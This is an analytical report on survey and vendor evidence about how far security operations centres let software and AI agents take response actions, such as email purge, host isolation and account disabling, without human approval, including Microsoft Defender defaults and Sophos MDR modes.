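The most detailed figures on individual actions are seven years old. *SANS 2019 Incident Response (IR) Survey* (Bromiley, 2019) listed 14 steps for remediating an incident. Respondents said whether they carried out each step manually, through automated systems or through a combination of both. The percentages imply that 89 people answered, so each person accounts for about 1.1 percentage points.

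Full automation was uncommon for every step, ranging from about 6% to 22% of respondents. It was most common for blocking the addresses of command-and-control servers, which attackers use to direct compromised computers. For this step, 22% had fully automated the blocking, 39% combined automatic and manual blocking, and 35% blocked only manually. No other step was even partly automated by a majority of respondents.

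No more than 18% of respondents had fully automated any other step, including isolating infected machines, quarantining affected hosts and killing rogue processes. At most 47% used any automation for these actions, counting those who combined automatic and manual work. For removing rogue files, 52% worked only by hand, and no more than 14% had fully automated the step. Like "partially" in Lemon's later surveys, the combined answer does not show whether a person approves each action.

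Address blocking ranked first, which fits the idea that organizations first automate actions that do little harm when they go wrong. But it does not explain why respondents so often removed files by hand, since losing one file is usually a small problem too. A likely reason is that the survey was about incidents. Antivirus software deletes much malware before anyone opens an incident, so responders mostly deal with the files it missed.

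Bromiley also compared some of the results with the previous year's, and the changes were mixed. The share of respondents who blocked command-and-control addresses only by hand fell from 46% in 2018 to 35% in 2019, which Bromiley welcomed as a gain in efficiency. Over the same year, the share who manually removed rogue files rose from 46% to 52%, and the share who manually updated policies and rules after an investigation rose from 52% to 58%.

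The 35% figure is based on 89 respondents, so its margin of error is about ten points even if the sample was random, and the 2018 figure is also uncertain. The 11-point fall may be real or due to chance. The two increases are smaller and more likely to be due to chance.

The list concentrates on computers and networks, so it also leaves out purging email and disabling accounts, which both matter a great deal today.

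### Incident response compared with detection, 2019 to 2021

Three other SANS surveys from the same period cover automation by phase of security work, such as detection and incident response. They show how far automation of response lagged behind that of detection, but not which actions software took.

The *2019 SANS Automation & Integration Survey* (Filkins, 2019) had 218 respondents, about 140 of whom answered the question on individual activities, judging by the reported percentages. Of these, 27% reported a high level of automation in monitoring and detection, 11% in incident response and 7% in remediation. 35% did remediation manually.

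Filkins defines automation as carrying out a sequence of tasks without human intervention, but warns that automated remediation carries risks that not every organization can safely take. Filkins suggests using automation to look up information, notify the people responsible and get their approval. A team that followed this advice could report a lot of automation while a person still approved every change to a system.

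The *2020 SANS Automation and Integration Survey* (Murdoch, 2020) drew 520 respondents and has more useful definitions. Low automation means a single task, such as a script that looks up an account. Medium automation links several tasks into a workflow and supports decisions. Only high automation centers on systems that act on their own and report the results. The 10% of respondents with high automation in incident response processing are therefore the survey's closest estimate of the share of organizations that use autonomous actions.

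Even that figure changes with the wording. When Murdoch's respondents rated how much they had automated each activity on a list, 20% reported a high level for "initiate and manage incident response", twice the share for "IR processing". Initiating a response can mean opening a case and assigning it to an analyst, which software can do without risk to the business.

The *SANS 2021 Automation and Integration Survey* (Filkins and Bromiley, 2021) found that the share of organizations with high automation in incident response processing had nearly tripled in a year, to 28%. Filkins and Bromiley credit better detection and response products. They also found that the pandemic had accelerated automation plans at about a third of organizations.

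| Survey | Activity | None or manual | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filkins, 2019 | Incident response | 28% | 35% | 20% | 11% |
| Filkins, 2019 | Remediation | 35% | 25% | 25% | 7% |
| Murdoch, 2020 | Incident response processing | 10% | 41% | 37% | 10% |
| Filkins and Bromiley, 2021 | Incident response processing | 2% | 25% | 43% | 28% |

A change in who answered probably explains part of the jump. In 2020, the top roles included security managers and security architects, while in 2021 business managers and auditors were among the four most common. The share of respondents who did not know how much of the security budget went to automation also fell from 43% to 9%, which would be surprising if the two groups were similar. Managers who see the budget may also view automation more favorably than the analysts who work with it.

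In 2024, Lemon found that only 16% of organizations had fully automated their response, which is another reason to doubt that 28% had largely automated it by 2021. The two figures make steady, rapid growth since 2019 hard to believe. They do not prove that organizations reduced their automation, because "high" in 2021 meant extensive automation, which is easier to claim than full automation.

Across these surveys, organizations have been more willing to let software find and sort threats than to let it act on them. The levels varied, but high automation was more common in detection or alert processing than in incident response every year, at 27% versus 11% in 2019, 24% versus 10% in 2020 and 36% versus 28% in 2021. The Tines survey found a similar order for AI in 2026.

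### Figures for each action

The table lists the figures that most closely match each action. Several describe a broader process or a different technology, so they can't be fairly ranked against one another. The column for approval gates is empty because these surveys do not separately count actions that wait for approval. The rows for email purge and account disabling are empty because the nearest figures combine each of them with other work.

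| Action | Share automated | Share gated | Source | Date | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email purge alone | | | | | |
| Phishing response, which may include email purge | 52% | | SANS Institute | 2024 | |
| Phishing response, which may include email purge | 37% | | Palo Alto Networks | 2022 | 266 |
| Removing rogue files | No more than 14% fully | | Bromiley | 2019 | 89 |
| Killing rogue processes | No more than 18% fully | | Bromiley | 2019 | 89 |
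| Blocking command-and-control addresses | 22% fully, 39% in combination with manual work | | Bromiley | 2019 | 89 |
| Host isolation | No more than 18% fully | | Bromiley | 2019 | 89 |
| Containment such as host isolation or account disabling | 26% use AI, with or without approval | | Tines survey in Cybersecurity Dive | 2026 | 70 |
| Account disabling alone | | | | | |

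## Surveys on how much authority AI is given

Several surveys from 2026 cover how much AI may do in a SOC without a person, rather than which individual actions it may take. In the largest, by the security vendor Darktrace, 70% of respondents said AI could act with human approval, and 14% said it could act independently. In a smaller survey by Prophet Security, 43% let AI take at least low-risk actions on its own. Neither company reports which actions the respondents had in mind.

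### Darktrace's levels of autonomy

Darktrace sells AI software that detects unusual activity in an organization's systems and can respond to it. The company has run an annual survey since 2024. For *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), AimPoint Group surveyed 1,540 security leaders and practitioners online in October and November 2025. They came from 14 countries and worked at organizations with at least 500 employees.

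Darktrace reports its results on autonomy under the heading "Level of AI autonomy in your SOC today" and gives no other question wording. It also breaks them down by role, including chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives in charge of security.

| Answer | All | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: AI can act independently and take some remediation actions | 14% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
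| Medium: AI can act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| Low: AI only recommends | 13% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| None: AI plays no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

The "high" answer requires only "some remediation actions". It fits a SOC whose AI quarantines files without approval but needs approval for everything else, yet staff there could easily choose "medium" because that describes most of what their AI does. The 14% figure therefore probably leaves out some organizations that allow at least one autonomous action. Like the Tines figure, it can also leave out automatic responses that involve no AI.

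Darktrace has since described the result more strongly. In a blog post that the Cloud Security Alliance republished in August 2026, it writes that 86% do not let AI take "even small remediation actions" without human oversight. The 86% is everyone who did not choose "high", including the 1% who were unsure, and none of the answers mentioned small actions. Darktrace also argues that waiting for human confirmation delays response and that removing the person saves analysts' time. It sells software that can act alone, so a low figure for autonomy supports its sales argument.

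The survey also shows that the tools an organization has bought are a poor guide to how much authority it gives them. Among respondents, 67% had security tools that included agentic AI, which plans and carries out multi-step tasks. Even if all of the 14% with high autonomy are in this group, about four in five respondents with agentic AI did not report that it could act independently.

"Human approval" may also come from outside the organization. In the same survey, 85% preferred to get new SOC capabilities as a managed service. If an analyst at an MDR firm approves each host isolation, the customer can accurately answer "medium" even though none of its own employees took part in the decision.

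### Executives report more autonomy than analysts

CISOs were twice as likely as architects and analysts to report high autonomy, a gap of nine percentage points. The sample included roughly 450 executives and 430 architects and analysts, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. These group sizes are approximate because Darktrace's published role shares add up to 112%.

CISOs and analysts disagreed even more about whether AI acts at all. Among analysts, 27% said that it only recommends actions, compared with 5% of CISOs. AI could act, with or without approval, according to 93% of CISOs and 67% of analysts (the "high" and "medium" answers combined).

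Darktrace thinks leaders believe they have deployed the most advanced technology, while practitioners have a more realistic view. It also found that executives and managers reported above-average use of every type of AI, which supports this interpretation. Darktrace suspects their answers may reflect vendors' hype.

Other explanations are possible. The survey did not pair executives with analysts from the same company, so the executives may work at organizations that automate more. Analysts can also be unaware of some automatic actions. For example, if a mail administrator has set up email purge, messages disappear without an analyst doing anything. Questioning an executive and an analyst at each company, and then checking the software's settings, would show who was right.

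The overall figure is closer to the leaders' answers because most respondents held leadership roles. If the architects and analysts described their SOCs more accurately than the leaders did, the actual share with high autonomy would be closer to 9% than 14%.

A survey by Exabeam, which sells software for analyzing security logs and user behavior, had a similar result. Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners* reports that 29% of teams trusted AI to act on its own, but only 10% of analysts did. These figures measure trust rather than permission, and an analyst may distrust an automatic action that the company has already switched on.

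Executives report greater AI autonomy, but they also worry more about AI governance. Rapid7's *AI Is Working in the SOC* (2026) found that executives were 1.6 times as likely as practitioners to be highly concerned about it. The analyst firm Omdia carried out the survey for Rapid7, which sells MDR services and security software. Executives answer for AI's mistakes in their SOC, so they have good reason to worry if they believe it acts alone. The survey included few practitioners. Of the 500 respondents, 41% were chief security officers or CISOs and 40% managed security operations, while only 3%, about 15 people, were threat hunters or incident responders.

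### Prophet Security's low-risk and medium-risk actions

*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a Prophet Security survey that distinguishes actions by risk, which brings it closer to the decisions SOCs make. Prophet sells AI that investigates alerts, and Kohgadai is its director of product marketing. The research firm ViB surveyed 250 security leaders and practitioners, of whom 40% ran AI in their SOC, 56% were evaluating or piloting it, and 4% had no plans to use it.

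The answers on autonomy were as follows:

| What AI may do | Share |
|---|---|
| Sort alerts with read-only access | 13% |
| Recommend actions that a person then carries out | 44% |
| Carry out low-risk actions automatically | 30% |
| Carry out medium-risk actions automatically as well | 13% |
| Act with full, unsupervised autonomy | 0% |

Kohgadai does not say whether these are percentages of all 250 respondents or only of the roughly 100 who ran AI. The second is more likely, because the surrounding results mostly concern AI users. In that case, the 43% who let AI carry out some actions are about 43 people, or 17% of the whole sample. Even if the 100 were a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points. If all 250 answered, many were describing what they allowed in a pilot or intended to allow later.

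Kohgadai also gives no definition or example of a low-risk action. Many SOCs would include email purge, and some respondents may have counted closing a false positive. Host isolation could be low-risk for a spare laptop, medium-risk for a salesperson's computer and high-risk for a payroll server. Two teams with identical settings could therefore give different answers, and a team that isolates laptops automatically could fall into either the 30% or the 13%.

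The results include no separate level for approval gates, the most common arrangement in Darktrace's survey. If an AI agent prepares a command to disable an account and runs it once an analyst clicks "approve", the nearest answer is that AI recommends and a person carries out the action, even though software carries it out. The 44% probably combines teams like this with teams whose analysts disable the account by hand in another program.

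The scale also has no option between medium-risk actions and full, unsupervised autonomy. A team might let software isolate servers during a ransomware attack, which is a high-risk action, but still supervise it by reviewing every isolation afterward. The 0% therefore does not show that nobody automates high-risk actions.

It also doesn't rule out full autonomy elsewhere. If none of 100 randomly chosen AI users grants full autonomy, the true share could still be as high as about 3%. A few AI users in the SANS AI survey called their deployment fully autonomous, but under a looser definition that allowed a little oversight.

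Some teams may limit AI to recommendations because their tools can't do more. Among the AI users, 72% had tried to build their own AI tools for the SOC, and 46% of those had abandoned the result, replaced it or never put it into use. Kohgadai writes that most in-house projects stall when they have to meet a consistent standard, connect to all the other security tools and send containment actions back to them. Prophet has a commercial interest in this claim, but the technical point is sound. A tool that summarizes alerts only has to read data, while a tool that isolates hosts needs permission to change other systems and a reliable way to undo its changes.

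### Autonomous investigation in the Dropzone and Flashpoint surveys

Dropzone AI also sells AI agents that investigate alerts. In its November 2026 survey, 39% of respondents used AI for autonomous investigations, but they did not necessarily let the AI respond to attacks.

A typical investigation might begin with an alert about a sign-in from an unusual country. An agent looks up where the employee normally works, checks whether the device is familiar, searches for new email forwarding rules and concludes that someone has stolen the password. It can do all this without human help and without changing anything, so the attacker stays signed in until a person or another automated step ends the session or disables the account.

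Organizations have a practical reason to allow autonomous investigation first. Kelly reports that, according to Dropzone, 55% of alerts are never investigated or validated, and only 2% of organizations fully investigate every alert. Without automation, many alerts would therefore go uninvestigated, whereas an analyst would usually still isolate a host, though minutes or hours later.

Letting software investigate alerts still carries risk. Dropzone AI's *Our Take on the 2026 Gartner® Hype Cycle for Security Operations* (2026), a commentary on research by the analyst firm Gartner, describes the worst failure of an investigating agent as a false negative, in which the agent judges a real threat harmless. If the agent is also allowed to close the alert, no analyst sees the mistake and the attack continues. A team that lets AI close alerts has therefore given it real authority, even if the AI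 can't make changes to any computer.

Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods), published a survey of a different group in October 2026. Gibson (2026) reports in *Threat intelligence teams turn to agentic AI as cyberthreats accelerate* that 25% of organizations used agentic AI in production to support their threat intelligence teams, 20% were piloting it and 35% planned to adopt it within 12 to 24 months. Palmer (2026) reports in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool* that the remaining 20% had no plans to use it.

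Palmer presents the 25% as a share of cybersecurity teams in general, but threat intelligence teams mostly collect and analyze information and seldom isolate hosts or disable accounts themselves. Their use of agents is therefore weak evidence about response in SOCs. The sample may also be very small. Neither article gives the number of respondents, but every nonzero percentage that Gibson reports is a multiple of five. A survey of 20 people would produce such percentages, and the 25% would then represent five people. Flashpoint may instead have rounded its results.

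Among surveyed teams that used or piloted agents, Palmer reports that the agents retrieved information, ranked alerts, monitored suspicious traffic, updated blocklists and blocked IP addresses. Blocking was also the most automated step in the 2019 SANS incident response survey. Palmer adds that some organizations let AI take automated actions that directly affect security operations, while many remain wary of giving it that authority. Palmer gives no percentages for either group and does not say whether a person approves each block.

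### Adoption figures and forecasts from analyst firms

Gartner and Omdia have published figures on how many organizations use AI agents in security. The figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things, and none shows what the agents are allowed to do without approval.

In a 2025 Gartner survey, 42% of cybersecurity leaders said their organizations were piloting or using AI agents for threat detection and response, according to MSSP Alert's *Hype Cycle for Security Operations, 2025* (2025). Another 46% planned to start the following year. The 42% doesn't separate detection from response, and it includes pilots, so a company that was testing one agent on old alerts would count.

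Gartner's estimate of the market is far lower. Its Hype Cycle is an annual chart of how expectations for new technologies rise and fall. According to Dropzone AI, the June 2026 edition puts the market penetration of AI SOC agents at 1% to 5% and that of AI assistants for cybersecurity at 20% to 50%. An assistant is a feature inside a product the customer already owns, such as a chat window in an EDR console, while an AI SOC agent is a separate system that works across several products.

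The estimate and the survey can both be right. Gartner notes that many features sold as "AI agents" are really assistants, so a security leader who uses one could answer yes in the survey without having anything Gartner counts as an agent. The market estimate may also leave out companies that are only piloting an agent.

Gartner's definition of AI SOC agents covers investigating alerts, reducing false positives, adding context, summarizing reports and advising on next steps. It does not mention carrying out containment, so even a much higher share for these agents would be weak evidence of autonomous action.

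Omdia's surveys suggest much wider use. Splunk's *The Dream Is Real* reports that 65% of the 400 IT and cybersecurity professionals Omdia surveyed worked at organizations that already used agentic AI in security operations. Splunk sells software that collects and searches security logs. In a separate report on 385 professionals in the United States and Canada, Omdia describes adoption as "rampant". These respondents evaluate, buy or manage security operations technology, so they are probably more likely than others to have AI agents or to recognize them.

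TechTarget's *The Agentic SOC* (2026), an e-book for Google, which sells a security operations platform, includes a third Omdia survey, of 300 people. Respondents chose up to three areas in which agentic AI seemed most promising. Faster threat detection came first with 39%, and improved incident response had 36%. The gap is much smaller than in the Tines survey, where far more respondents used AI for detection than for containment. Respondents may see promise in automated response long before they permit it, and "improved incident response" also includes AI that only drafts a plan.

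Gartner's best-known forecast on the subject is that 70% of large SOCs will pilot AI agents by 2028 to help analysts sort and investigate alerts, and that 15% will achieve measurable improvements "without structured evaluation". The headline of Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026), a sponsored article by a product manager at Prophet Security, shortens this to 70% of SOCs and only 15% seeing results, leaving out the word "large", the date and the condition about evaluation. Without that condition, a warning to test products carefully reads as a prediction that most projects will fail.

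The forecast is also lower than security leaders' plans implied. If everyone in Gartner's 2025 survey had followed through on their plans, 88% would have been using or piloting agents by 2026. The forecast covers only large SOCs, so the two figures don't strictly conflict, but the gap is another reason to treat stated plans with caution.

| Source | Figure | What kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner survey in MSSP Alert | 42% piloting or using AI agents for detection and response | Respondents' reports, 2025 |
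| Gartner survey in MSSP Alert | Another 46% starting the following year | Respondents' plans, 2025 |
| Gartner Hype Cycle in Dropzone AI | 1% to 5% market penetration of AI SOC agents | Analysts' estimate, 2026 |
| Omdia survey in Splunk | 65% using agentic AI in security operations | Respondents' reports |
| Omdia survey in Splunk | 56% expecting a fully autonomous SOC | Respondents' expectations |
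| Gartner report in Help Net Security | 70% of large SOCs piloting AI agents by 2028 | Analysts' forecast |

### Comfort with autonomy and preference for oversight

Other surveys measure attitudes, and small changes in wording can make security professionals appear more or less willing to let AI act alone. CIO Influence reports that 77% of security professionals had at least some comfort with letting autonomous AI act without human oversight. In a survey by Cyware, which sells threat intelligence and automation software, 77% preferred AI tools that work with analyst oversight to tools that act fully independently. Cyware surveyed just over 100 people at the RSA security conference, according to TechIntelPro (2026).

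The two results are compatible, because an analyst can be somewhat comfortable with software that purges phishing emails on its own and still prefer oversight when given the choice. "At least some comfort" also covers any level from slight to strong, while Cyware's respondents had to choose between oversight and full independence. Neither result shows what the respondents' own software was allowed to do.

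In Rapid7's survey, 92% of respondents agreed that human oversight remains essential, according to Cyber Daily. That statement is general enough that someone who has enabled automatic host isolation and reviews the log weekly could agree with it, as could someone who approves every action individually.

Strike48, which sells AI agents for security teams, surveyed 100 security leaders for its *Agentic Security Survey* (2026). It asked about first-level SOC work, which is mainly sorting new alerts, but not about particular response actions. While 84% thought AI agents should do this work, only 22% were ready to automate it fully. Many leaders apparently want a person involved even at this stage, which comes before most containment. Those who were ready to automate had not necessarily done so, and the respondents' analysts might have answered differently.

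### For comparison: AI outside security operations

Surveys of general IT operations show a similar reluctance. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 90% of companies wanted to move toward autonomous IT operations within two years, but 77% said their organization hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. Respondents reported that 19% of their IT operations were automated. As in the security surveys, the technical specialists who run the systems favored supervision more than business and IT leaders did, so the gap between leaders and practitioners is probably not unique to SOCs.

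Managers describe much more autonomy in ordinary business software. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers research firm Vanson Bourne's survey of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For each of five types of AI, 54% to 59% said their teams' systems could act within set rules without routine review, or complete whole processes without human approval. The share was highest for chatbots and virtual agents.

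That is roughly four times Darktrace's 14%, but the Vanson Bourne answers use a lower threshold for AI authority. A chatbot that tells customers when a shop opens acts within set rules without routine review, and so does antivirus software that quarantines known malware. Few security teams would say that using such antivirus software gives AI authority over their response. Pogorelec also points out that the managers were reporting on their own teams, so the figures reflect what they believe is running.

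Far fewer organizations use AI agents specifically. According to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* (2026), 17% of organizations in its survey of technology executives had deployed them, and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Most deployments have a narrow scope, according to Gartner.

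## Vendor records: default settings and the share of customers who switch actions on

Vendors can often look up whether a customer's software waits for approval before it quarantines a file, which a survey respondent may not know. In January 2021, for example, Microsoft compared how much malware customers at different levels of automation had removed, so it must have known which level each customer used. Vendors have published little of this data. Microsoft documents which actions run by default, but it, Darktrace and Sophos do not appear to publish the share of their customers who let software take a particular action without approval.

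### Defaults, opt-in rates and counts

A vendor can disclose a default, an opt-in rate or a count of actions, and these are easy to confuse. A default is the setting a new customer gets without choosing anything. Some customers change it, and older customers may still have the default from the year they signed up. An opt-in rate is better evidence of what organizations are willing to enable, because every customer it counts chose to switch the action on. For an action that is on by default, the equivalent figure is the share of customers who have switched it off.

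Vendors most like to announce how many actions their software took, but that count doesn't show what share of customers opted in. For example, a vendor whose software isolated 4,000 hosts last year could have an opt-in rate of 90%, if 900 of the 1,000 customers who own the feature switched it on, or 2%, if 400 of 20,000 did. The average would be between four and five isolations per opted-in customer in the first case and ten in the second. The count also depends on attackers, so it can double in a year with more attacks without any customer changing a setting.

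### Files on computers

Microsoft's EDR product, Defender for Endpoint, spent years investigating alerts automatically. An investigation examined the files, processes and services connected with an alert and judged each one malicious, suspicious or clean. For anything malicious it created a remediation action, such as quarantining the file or stopping the service. Whether the action then ran without approval depended on the automation level of the computer. Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* lists five:

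| Level | Which actions wait for approval |
|---|---|
| Full | None |
| Semi, core folders | Those on files in operating system folders |
| Semi, non-temporary folders | Those on files outside temporary folders |
| Semi, all folders | Those on all files |
| No automated response | None, because no investigation runs |

Microsoft's default setting originally required approval for every action. Customers who created their tenant (their own instance of Microsoft's cloud service) on or after 16 August 2020 got full automation by default. In January 2021, Microsoft announced that existing customers who had opted into preview features would also move to full automation from 16 February. It said it had improved the accuracy of its malware detection and added a way to undo actions. Other existing customers stayed at the Semi level for all folders unless they changed the setting themselves.

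These defaults apply only if the customer has not sorted its computers into device groups. A company with device groups sets an automation level for each one, and Microsoft did not change those levels. In Defender for Business, a version for smaller companies, full automation applies to every computer and the customer cannot change it.

A tenant's age can therefore matter more than its owner's decisions. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026) confirms that Microsoft's documentation still gave the same defaults on 31 August 2026. Everywan points out that a tenant from 2018 or 2019 may have required manual approval for repairs for years. A pending action lapses after seven days, which has the same effect as rejecting it. If nobody at the company checks the list, requiring approval works much like switching the action off. Everywan sells managed EDR and profits from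 this worry, but its reasoning follows from Microsoft's documented rules.

Even under full automation, when an investigation found the same suspect item on ten or more devices, a person had to approve expanding the investigation to those devices. This gave someone a chance to notice a bad detection rule before it affected a whole department.

In September 2026 Microsoft stopped running these investigations as a separate feature. According to Microsoft's *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026), detection and response on computers now run automatically as part of the always-on antivirus. The notice does not mention the automation levels, so it is unclear whether an older customer at the Semi level is still asked to approve file actions. For most other customers, the antivirus now quarantines malicious files automatically.

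### Delivered email

Microsoft's products can remove a delivered email in two ways, with opposite defaults. Zero-hour auto purge is on by default for malware, phishing and spam, and it covers every mailbox hosted in Microsoft's cloud without a special license. Email investigations, which require the more expensive Defender for Office 365 Plan 2, by default need the SOC's approval before an email is removed.

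The purge's effect on a message depends on the verdict and the customer's mail policy. Microsoft quarantines messages that contain malware or that it judges with high confidence to be phishing. Under the default policy, it moves other phishing messages to the junk folder, where the recipient can still find them, and it moves spam only if it is unread. Some policy choices prevent the purge of lower-confidence phishing. For example, if a company marks such messages with a warning in the subject line, the software leaves them in the inbox even when it recognizes them after delivery. That company would still appear in Microsoft's records as having the purge switched on.

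An email investigation starts from a malicious file or link, groups every message that contains it into a cluster, and proposes deleting the copies still in mailboxes. According to Microsoft's *Automated remediation in Automated investigation and response (AIR)*, administrators can let these deletions run without approval. They choose which types of cluster to include, and the software then "soft deletes" the messages, which remain recoverable for as long as the mailbox's retention settings allow. Clusters of more than 10,000 messages still need a person's approval.

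Microsoft introduced this option in 2025 for clusters based on files and links, and extended it that December to clusters of similar messages. It is off by default for both, so the share of customers who use it would be a true opt-in rate for one form of email purge. Microsoft does not appear to publish that share.

A company that keeps both default settings purges some phishing emails automatically and holds others for approval, so it could not accurately answer yes or no if a survey asked whether it automates email purge. Microsoft does not explain why the defaults differ. One likely reason is that an investigation can delete thousands of messages because of a verdict on a single file or link. The limit of 10,000 suggests that Microsoft considered the risk of large mistakes.

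Microsoft has also been extending the automatic purge to Teams, its workplace chat program. Microsoft (2025) announced that from 6 January 2026 it would turn on the purge of malicious Teams messages for customers of the cheaper Defender for Office 365 Plan 1, unless they opted out before that date. Customers who missed the notice have had the purge running since January without deciding to enable it.

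### Accounts and whole computers

More disruptive actions also run by default, through a separate feature called automatic attack disruption, which Microsoft introduced in November 2022. The feature combines alerts from computers, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, works out which accounts and machines the attacker controls, and contains them while the attack is in progress. Appel's guide for administrators, *Configure automatic attack disruption in Microsoft Defender XDR*, describes it as automatically enabled for customers of Microsoft's combined security suite.

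In October 2023 Microsoft extended the feature to customers who had only Defender for Endpoint and described its new action, containing a user, as "on by default". A June 2026 version of Microsoft's overview also lists disabling an account and blocking communication with a suspicious device. Microsoft added automatic isolation of workstations as a preview in May 2026, according to its release notes.

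According to Microsoft's setup instructions, attack disruption runs without manual approval even on computers at the Semi automation level, and a customer who wants to exempt a group of computers has to set it to no automated response. An older customer's software could therefore have needed approval to quarantine a file but not to disable an employee's account, which is the reverse of automating the least disruptive actions first.

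Automatic containment makes more sense when weighed by expected harm, because mistaken containments should be rare and waiting is harmful when an intruder is already moving between machines. To keep mistakes rare, Microsoft tests new detectors in a mode that only records what they would have done, then releases them gradually. Its 99% precision figure describes the detectors' average quality, so accuracy may vary between customers.

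Even when the feature is on, it may be unable to act because the customer hasn't set up what it requires. Disabling an account kept on a company's own servers requires a sensor on the servers that check sign-ins. Containing a device automatically requires device discovery to be set to the standard level. For accounts at Okta or Amazon Web Services, the customer has to connect another Microsoft product first, and that support is still in preview. A customer's own scripts can also undo an action. Microsoft gives the example of a script that regularly checks that every active employee has a working account, which could restore an attacker's access during an attack.

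Customers can exempt particular accounts, devices and IP addresses from automated responses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* advises against it because exemptions can weaken the protection. Microsoft does not appear to publish how many customers use exemptions or what they exempt. Those figures would be better evidence of where companies want a person involved than survey answers about "partial" automation. They might show, for example, that many companies exempt servers but few exempt laptops.

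The table shows what happens in Microsoft's products if the customer changes nothing and meets the technical requirements.

| Action | Default | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Purging delivered malware, phishing and spam | Runs without approval | Current documentation, undated |
| Deleting email clusters found by an investigation | Waits for approval | Option to automate added in 2025 |
| Purging malicious Teams messages, Plan 1 | Runs without approval | Since 6 January 2026 |
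| Quarantining files, tenants created before 16 August 2020 | Waits for approval | Documented until August 2026, unclear since |
| Quarantining files, newer tenants | Runs without approval | Since 16 August 2020 |
| Containing a user | Runs without approval | Since October 2023, at first as a preview |
| Disabling an account | Runs without approval | Documentation of June 2026 |
| Isolating a workstation | Runs without approval, in preview | Since May 2026 |

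Every dated change in the table gives software more freedom or lets customers give it more. The table does not show how many customers kept these settings, and other vendors may have chosen differently. SentinelOne's false alerts of February 2026 showed that some of its customers switch enforcement on and others do not, but its account of the incident did not give the number in each group.

### Darktrace's confirmation mode

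Darktrace's response product, which it called Antigena in 2021, can act on its own or run in "human confirmation mode", in which it proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. IT Brief UK reports that many organizations start in confirmation mode, but gives no number. AAA Washington, an American motoring organization, started this way. Its account in Darktrace's *Keep the car running* describes it as "naturally risk-averse" and says its staff wanted to see which actions Antigena would recommend and judge their accuracy and severity.

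If customers commonly start this way, the opt-in rate will depend on how long they have had the product. Darktrace's *Final Results* (2021) reports that the number of customers grew from 3,858 to 5,605 in the year to June 2021, so at least 31% of customers at the end of that year had joined during it. Suppose that every customer bought Antigena, kept it in confirmation mode for the first year, and then let it act alone. Darktrace's opt-in rate would still have been no higher than 69%. A single year's rate therefore cannot distinguish customers who are still testing the software from those who have decided against letting it act. Darktrace would need to report the rate by how long customers have had the product.

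The operating highlights in those results cover revenue, customer numbers and the rate at which customers leave, but not the share who let Antigena act without confirmation. In Darktrace's later opinion survey, 14% of respondents reported high AI autonomy, but this is not the missing share, because the survey asked people about their SOCs and did not count settings in Darktrace's product.

### Counts that sound like adoption rates

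In November 2021, Darktrace (2021) told shareholders that Antigena "stops an attack somewhere in the world every single minute", or about 526,000 attacks a year. Darktrace had more than 5,900 customers at the time. If all of them used Antigena, it stopped an average of about 89 attacks a year for each customer. If only 590 used it, the average was about 890, or between two and three a day. Both averages are plausible for software that reacts to unusual activity on large networks, so the count can't establish whether 10% or 100% of customers had opted in.

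According to the same statement, 86% of customers had two or more Darktrace products. This figure does measure a share of customers, but the second product need not have been Antigena, and a customer who bought Antigena could still have confirmed every action by hand. Darktrace also said that its AI stopped ransomware within one second on average. Nobody can review and confirm an action that fast, so the average probably describes cases where the software acted alone, but it doesn't show how common those cases were.

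When Microsoft announced user containment in October 2023, it reported that the feature had saved more than 6,500 devices from encryption since August. The device count doesn't show how many companies used the feature. A few large networks could account for thousands of devices, and Microsoft wrote that the medical research lab in its example was one of "a handful" of customers in the preview. The total also includes devices in simulated attacks run by security testers whom companies had hired. Microsoft added that the feature had saved 91% of targeted devices from encryption attempts. This percentage measures how well containment worked during attacks and doesn't depend on the share of eligible customers who had the feature switched on.

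### What MDR customers authorize

Sophos asks each MDR customer to decide in advance how much Sophos analysts may do without asking. In Collaborate mode, the Sophos operations team needs written authorization before it takes a response action. In Authorize mode, the team contains threats without asking and tells the customer what it did. According to Sophos's *More About Threat Response Mode*, Collaborate also lets the customer's own staff or another IT provider carry out some of the actions.

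Customers who choose Collaborate can tick a box that lets Sophos act as if they had chosen Authorize when it phones all of their contacts and none responds. Such a customer may approve every host isolation during the working day, while Sophos isolates hosts without approval at night. This is sensible because waiting is riskier at night, but even an exact count of customers in each mode would not show how often Sophos needed a customer's approval.

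Trend Micro also lets customers choose between automatic and manual approval for investigative steps, but some steps, such as collecting detailed evidence from a computer, are available only with automatic approval. If Trend Micro reported that most customers had enabled automatic approval for at least one action, many of them might have done so only to let analysts collect evidence.

An agreement with an MDR firm can also exclude particular hosts or accounts, as the exclusion list in Microsoft's product does. A hospital might let the firm isolate office laptops at any hour but require a phone call before it acts on the server that holds patient records. The hospital would still count as having authorized isolation in an opt-in rate, even though the exception covers the machine it worries about most.

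As with Trend Micro's automatic setting, an analyst still makes the decision in Sophos's Authorize mode, so the actions are not autonomous. The analyst may notice that an apparent attack is a planned software update, or that dozens of identical alerts point to a faulty detection rule. Software acting alone would isolate the hosts anyway unless someone had foreseen the problem. Choosing Authorize is therefore good evidence that a customer trusts Sophos to act, but much weaker evidence that the customer trusts software to act without a person.

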